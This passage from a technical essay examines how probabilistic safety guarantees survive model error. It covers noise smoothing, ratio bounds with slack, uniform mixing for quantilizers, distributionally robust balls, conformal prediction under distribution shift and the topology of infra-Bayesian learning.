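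A team can also add the noise only in the analysis. If the water level is at or above the brim, adding the noise leaves it there with probability at least one half, so the real overflow probability is at most twice the probability with noise. For the earlier tank, whose modelled peak is five standard deviations below the brim, a $W_1$ error of 1 millimetre and noise of 0.2 metres give a bound of 0.0044 on the real overflow probability, compared with 0.0034 from the best margin.

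Adding noise at every step can limit how far apart the real and modelled distributions over whole trajectories are. Suppose that from any given state, the real system's next state and the model's prediction are at most $e$ apart. If both add Gaussian noise of scale $s$ at each step, the KL divergence between their $n$-step histories is at most $ne^2/(2s^2)$. With $e=1$ millimetre and $s=1$ centimetre, this bound is 0.25 nats after 50 steps, which limits TV to about 0.35. The bound holds even if the system magnifies small differences by 10% per step, but such a system also magnifies the noise. After 50 steps, the noise alone has a standard deviation of about 2.6 metres.

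Adding noise helps little when the approximation puts a small probability far from where it belongs. If the approximation moves probability 0.001 from 0 to 1,000,000, noise with $s=0.1$ makes the KL divergence of the approximation from the truth finite, but still about 50 billion nats.

On a computer, the noise must also be sampled exactly, because ordinary generators of Laplace and Gaussian noise make some outputs impossible. Canonne and colleagues use a discrete Gaussian, which takes only whole-number values and gives $x$ a probability proportional to $e^{-(x-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}$. They sample from it exactly, using random bits and whole-number arithmetic. For shifts by whole numbers, they prove the same upper bound on the divergence as for the continuous Gaussian. A system with continuous outcomes has to round them to a grid first, which can push two outcomes up to one grid step further apart.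 For outcomes 0.01 apart, a grid step of 0.001 and $s=0.1$, the upper bound on the KL divergence rises from 0.005 to about 0.006.

Randomized smoothing uses noise to protect image classifiers, which may change their answer when somebody alters a picture very slightly. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the picture and returns the label that the original classifier gives most often. Suppose a label has probability $p$ on these noisy copies. If an attacker moves the picture a distance $\delta$, the label's probability is still at least

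$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\delta/s\big),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. With $p=0.99$ and $s=0.5$, the label keeps its majority for every change shorter than 1.16. This requires no continuity from the original classifier, but it does have to recognise noisy pictures.

### Ratio bounds with slack

A likelihood-ratio bound can fail because of a single outcome with a tiny probability. The obvious repair is to forgive a small amount of probability:

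$$P(A)\le C\cdot Q(A)+d\quad\text{for every event }A.$$

Approximate differential privacy has this form, with $C=e^{\varepsilon}$ and $d$ usually written as $\delta$. For a given $C$, the smallest possible $d$ is the sum of $P(x)-C\,Q(x)$ over all outcomes where this difference is positive. This minimum equals the TV distance when $C=1$, and the guarantee reduces to a pure ratio bound when $d=0$.

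Canonne and colleagues explain why some privacy methods need the slack. Suppose a system hides a count by adding the number of heads in 100 fair coin tosses. If two databases have counts of 50 and 51, an output of 50 is possible only for the first. That output has a probability of only $2^{-100}$, but it makes the likelihood ratio infinite. With $C=2$, a slack of about 0.00003 covers this output and all others that are more than twice as likely under the first database.

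The repaired bound survives small TV errors. Suppose it holds for $P$ and $Q$, and the real distributions $P'$ and $Q'$ each differ from them by at most $e$ in TV. Then

$$P'(A)\le P(A)+e\le C\,Q(A)+d+e\le C\,Q'(A)+d+e(1+C).$$

With $C=100$ and $e=10^{-6}$, the slack grows by about 0.0001. The bound for a quantilizer with a learned base policy had this form, with $C=1/q$ and slack $e/q$.

The repair is worthless when the tolerated probability of harm is smaller than $d$. A system that publishes the entire database with probability $d$, and otherwise reveals nothing, satisfies the definition with $C=1$. Similarly, the guarantee allows an agent to cause a catastrophe with probability $d$ even if the trusted policy never does. If the tolerated probability is one in a million and $C=100$, the TV errors must stay below about $10^{-8}$, which is very hard to confirm from data. The slack also means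 that the guarantee again requires an upper limit $M$ on damage, since the slack can add up to $dM$ to the expected damage.

Slack works much better in combination with noise. Suppose we can pair the outcomes of $P$ and $Q$ so that no pair is more than $\delta$ apart, and let $t=\delta/s$. A conversion that Canonne and colleagues quote from earlier work then gives, for every $d$, a ratio bound between $P_s$ and $Q_s$ with

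$$\ln C=\tfrac12t^2+t\sqrt{2\ln(1/d)}.$$

For $t=0.1$ and a catastrophe that has probability $10^{-9}$ under $Q_s$:

| Slack $d$ | $C$ | Bound on the catastrophe under $P_s$ |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 1.46 | 0.001 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 1.70 | 0.000001 |
| $10^{-9}$ | 1.91 | $2.9\times10^{-9}$ |
| $10^{-12}$ | 2.11 | $2.1\times10^{-9}$ |

The TV bound for the same noise is 0.04, so this bound improves on it by a factor of nearly 20 million. The improvement depends on limiting the largest displacement, because a limit on the average would allow a rare outcome to move far enough to become catastrophic.

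### Mixing in a uniform distribution

Another way to keep ratios finite is to remove the zeros. Let $U$ be the uniform distribution over $N$ outcomes, and replace $Q$ with $Q'=(1-\lambda)Q+\lambda U$. Every outcome then has probability at least $\lambda/N$ under $Q'$, so no distribution can give an outcome more than $N/\lambda$ times the probability that $Q'$ gives it. With 1,000 outcomes and $\lambda=0.01$, that factor is 100,000.

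As a safety bound this is empty. An action that $Q$ rules out has probability $10^{-5}$ under $Q'$, and 100,000 times $10^{-5}$ is 1. If $Q'$ serves as a base policy, the repair does real damage, because it makes every forbidden action possible. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 actions are forbidden and that they rank highest on the agent's utility function. They have a total probability of 0.0001 under $Q'$, so a 0.01-quantilizer takes one of them 1% of the time, and a KL limit of 9.2 nats lets an agent take them every time. Without the mixing, neither agent could take them at all. (The pessimistic imitator does the opposite and removes probability wherever its models disagree.)

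Mixing makes more sense for a forecaster, whose log loss becomes infinite if it rules out something that then happens. With $\lambda=0.01$, mixing adds at most about 0.01 nats to the loss of each prediction. The algorithm in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) forecasts by running an imaginary betting market in which each hypothesis is a bettor. To mix in a uniform distribution, it adds a bettor that always predicts that distribution, so the market never gives an outcome probability zero and the updates never divide by zero. If this bettor starts with 0.1% of the wealth, the error bounds barely change.

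### Guarding against a whole ball of distributions

The team can leave the system unchanged and prove its guarantee for every distribution within a radius $r$ of its model, an approach statisticians call distributionally robust. As in the margin bound, $A^m$ is the set of outcomes within distance $m$ of $A$.

| Radius $r$ measured in | Highest probability of a catastrophe $A$ | Highest expected damage |
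|---|---|---|
| TV | $P(A)+r$, up to 1 | at most $\mathbb{E}_P[h]+rM$, if damage lies between 0 and $M$ |
| $W_1$ | at most $P(A^m)+r/m$, for any $m>0$ | at most $\mathbb{E}_P[h]+Lr$, if damage changes by at most $L$ per unit |
| Largest displacement | at most $P(A^r)$ | at most $\mathbb{E}_P[h]+Lr$, if damage changes by at most $L$ per unit |

For balls in $W_1$, the worst-case harm is continuous even if the original harm is not. Write $v(r)$ for the worst-case probability of $A$ over the ball of radius $r$ around $P$, and let $P'$ be another distribution within $\eta$ of $P$. By the triangle inequality, the ball of radius $r$ around $P'$ lies inside the ball of radius $r+\eta$ around $P$, so its worst case is at most $v(r+\eta)$. Now take any distribution in that larger ball and mix it with $P$, giving it weight $r/(r+\eta)$. The mixture is within $r$ of $P$, and the catastrophe keeps at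 least that fraction of its probability. Hence

$$v(r+\eta)\le\Big(1+\frac\eta r\Big)v(r)\le v(r)+\frac\eta r.$$

Swapping $P$ and $P'$ gives the same bound in the other direction. The worst-case probability of any catastrophe therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/r$ in $W_1$. With $r=1$ millimetre, moving the model by a micrometre changes the worst-case probability by at most 0.001.

This continuity requires a large safety margin when the harm must be very rare. If the modelled water level is exactly $b$ below the brim, a $W_1$ ball of radius $r<b$ allows up to $r/b$ of the probability to move to the brim. For $r=1$ millimetre, a level 1 metre below the brim has a worst-case overflow probability of 0.001. Reducing this to one in a million would take a gap of a kilometre. If the ball instead limits the largest displacement to 1 millimetre, the worst-case probability is zero whenever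 the gap exceeds 1 millimetre. The guarantee then holds for every distribution in the ball, but it is still discontinuous because the jump has only moved from the brim to a point 1 millimetre below it.

The choice of distance also decides whether the ball includes distributions that assign probability to values outside the data. Suppose a team has recorded 1,000 peaks of a tank's water level, the highest of them 20 centimetres below the brim. Every distribution $Q$ with a finite $\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert\text{data})$ puts all its probability on the recorded values, so every distribution in a KL ball of any finite radius assigns overflow a probability of zero. A $W_1$ ball of radius 1 millimetre includes distributions in which overflow has a positive probability. That probability is at most 0.005, because any probability mass moved from the recorded values to overflow has to move at least 20 centimetres.

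In *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025) object that f-divergences, which are built from probability ratios, rule out outcomes not seen in the data. Total variation is an exception, since a ball of radius $r$ lets a share $r$ of the probability move anywhere. A ball of radius $r$ based on $\mathrm{KL}(\text{data}\Vert Q)$ also allows unseen outcomes, with a total probability of up to $1-e^{-r}$.

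### A test with image classifiers

Aolaritei and colleagues use a ball with two radii, $\varepsilon$ and $\rho$. It contains every distribution we can get from $P$ by moving any of its probability a distance of at most $\varepsilon$, and then moving a share of at most $\rho$ any distance. The ball therefore covers both displacement errors and misplaced rare mass. For every distribution in it, the probability of a catastrophe is at most $P(A^\varepsilon)+\rho$, where $A^\varepsilon$ is the set of outcomes within $\varepsilon$ of a catastrophe. With $\varepsilon=0$ the ball is a TV ball, and with $\rho=0$ it limits only the largest displacement.

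They apply it to conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels instead of a single guess. The method gives each combination of picture and label a score, which is low if the label is plausible according to the classifier. It then computes the scores of the correct labels for some calibration pictures and picks a threshold that about 90% of these scores don't exceed. For a new picture, it returns all labels that score at or below the threshold. If the new picture comes from the same distribution as the calibration pictures, the set contains the correct label with at least 90% probability.

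If the scores may shift within the ball, the method raises the percentage of calibration scores that the threshold must cover, by an amount that depends on the share $\rho$, and then adds $\varepsilon$ to the threshold. For example, with 1,000 calibration pictures and $\rho=0.05$, it uses the 952nd lowest score plus $\varepsilon$, where the standard method uses the 901st. If the score changes by at most $k$ per unit of change in the picture, moving pictures by up to $u$ moves their scores by at most $ku$.

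The researchers tested this on handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs (ImageNet). They added random noise between $-u$ and $u$ to every pixel of the test pictures and replaced a share $p$ of the correct labels with neighbouring ones. The settings ranged from $p=0.01$ with $u=0.25$ to $p=0.05$ with $u=1$, and each test used 30 random splits into calibration and test pictures. Standard conformal prediction fell further below the 90% coverage target as the perturbations grew, while the robust version met it in every setting. A rival method based on a chi-squared ball also met the target, but its prediction sets were much larger on the digits and similar in size on ImageNet. The researchers had to tune the ball's radius separately for each setting.

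These results don't fully test the theorem. The researchers knew $p$ and $u$ because they had chosen them. They also set $k=2$, without a proof to justify it, because the estimated worst-case value made the bound too loose.

A third dataset, iWildCam, contains a real shift. The task is to identify animals in camera-trap pictures. The calibration pictures came from the same cameras as the training data, and the test pictures came from different camera positions and dates. With both radii at zero, coverage was below 90%. Combinations of $\varepsilon$ up to 2 and $\rho$ up to 0.02 restored 90% coverage, and the smallest that sufficed gave sets of about 7 of the 182 labels. But the researchers identified these combinations from the test results, and they leave estimating the radii in advance to future work.

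*When Environments Shift*, a 2026 paper, applies the same two-part correction to safe planning in environments that differ from the training environment. The choice of $\rho$ matters even more there than in labelling pictures. If $\rho$ is at least as large as the tolerated failure rate, distributions in the ball can require arbitrarily large thresholds, so the only safe prediction set contains everything. A planner that tolerates one failure in a million would need a $\rho$ below one in a million.

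### The topology of infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism builds worst-case sets into the theory of learning. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, studies an agent that repeatedly chooses an action and sees an outcome. Each hypothesis assigns every action a credal set, which is a closed convex set of distributions over outcomes. An action's value is its lowest expected reward over the distributions in that set. In one example, the agent controls a city's traffic lights. Residents make a predictable total number of trips to the beach and the cinema but split them unpredictably, so the credal set contains every distribution with the right expected total.

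"Closed" here means closed under weak convergence, so a credal set contains the weak limit of every sequence of its members. Rewards must then be continuous, because closing a set can change the worst case for a discontinuous reward but not for a continuous one. For example, the hypothesis that the water in a tank always stays strictly below the brim is a set that isn't closed. Closing it adds the distribution in which the water is exactly at the brim. If reaching the brim counts as a catastrophe, the highest probability of catastrophe jumps from 0 to 1. If damage instead rises steadily from 0 at one centimetre below the brim to 1 at the brim, the worst case is 1 with or without the added distribution, because the original set already contains distributions with damage arbitrarily close to 1.

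If the catastrophe begins only above the brim, closing the hypothesis doesn't raise the catastrophe's highest probability, but the harm still jumps when the hypothesis changes from "exactly at the brim" to "slightly above it".

Total variation would permit both catastrophes, but it is too strict for learning about an infinite future. Over infinitely many tosses, any two coins with different biases, such as the fair coin and the 0.501 coin, are at a TV distance of 1, so no finite list of hypotheses comes close to all of them. Weak convergence gives less weight to differences that show up late. If two sequences that first differ at toss $t$ are $0.9^t$ apart, the $W_1$ distance between the 0.501 coin and the fair coin is at most 0.009, and a finite list of hypotheses can come within any chosen distance of every coin.

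The same choice determines which harms an infra-Bayesian guarantee can cover directly:

| Harm | Continuous? |
|---|---|
| The water rises above the brim | No |
| Damage that rises steadily over the last centimetre below the brim | Yes |
| An accident happens in the first 1,000 steps, with finitely many possible observations per step | Yes |
| An accident ever happens | No |
| Damage of $0.99^t$ for a first accident at step $t$ | Yes |
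| The long-run share of accidents exceeds 1% | No |

The indicator of a catastrophe, which is 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 otherwise, is therefore excluded whenever outcomes can get arbitrarily close to the catastrophe. Replacing it with a ramp of width $m$ gives a Lipschitz constant of $1/m$, and the resulting bound is at least as good as the margin bound. For accidents without a deadline, discounting works. In the earlier example of a trap that the system enters with probability 0.0001 at each step, the discounted damage is about 0.01 and goes to zero as the error does, but an accident at step 1,000 counts for only 0.00004.

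Conditioning has a similar restriction. The theory allows updates on a finite record of discrete observations because such a record has a continuous indicator. Updating on a continuous measurement requires a fuzzy event, whose indicator falls gradually from 1 to 0.

With finitely many outcomes, every reward is continuous and the bare indicator is permitted. Appel and Kosoy prove their main forecasting bound in this setting and measure errors with the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities:

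$$D_H(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_x\Big(\sqrt{P(x)}-\sqrt{Q(x)}\Big)^2}.$$

Like TV, this distance doesn't depend on how far apart two outcomes are. It stays between 0 and 1 even if the supports differ, and the same sequences converge under both distances. Appel and Kosoy use it in one direction only, to measure how far the forecast is from the nearest distribution that the true hypothesis allows.

A forecast can have zero error by this measure and still be too optimistic. In one of the paper's examples, the true hypothesis says only that the reward is at least 0.7, the actual reward is always 0.8, and the forecaster keeps predicting 0.9. To prevent this, the paper's betting market includes a pessimistic bettor who profits whenever the market overestimates rewards. With 99% probability, the total overestimate after 10,000 rounds is then at most about 470, or 0.047 per round.

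If there are infinitely many hypotheses, Appel and Kosoy pick a finite list such that every hypothesis is within Hellinger distance $\varepsilon$ of one on the list, and enlarge each credal set on the list by $\varepsilon$. At least one enlarged set then contains the truth. Like slack, the enlargement has the side effect of allowing a forbidden outcome some probability, here up to about $2\varepsilon^2$, or 0.0002 for $\varepsilon=0.01$.

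The guarantee limits regret, which is how far the agent's total reward falls short of the best total it could have secured in the worst case. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so even the most harmful outcome adds at most 1 to regret in a single round. A regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds is an excellent learning result, but the agent could still have received zero reward in 100 of those rounds. The framework also assumes that the same choices and hypotheses remain available in every round, so it doesn't cover an accident that prevents further rounds.

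For continuous outcomes, a designer can keep the bare indicator and restrict the hypotheses instead of softening the harm. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) notes that the σ-smooth distributions, which make no event more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as it is under a fixed base distribution (often the uniform one), form a credal set. If the base is uniform, their densities have a common upper limit, so none of them puts positive probability on the exact level of the brim. Within this set, the probability of overflow is continuous in $W_1$, at the square-root rate that holds for bounded densities. Gaussian noise in the physical system imposes such a limit, since noise with standard deviation $s$ keeps the density of a single number below $0.4/s$. Without noise, the restriction excludes the controller that fills the tank to the brim.
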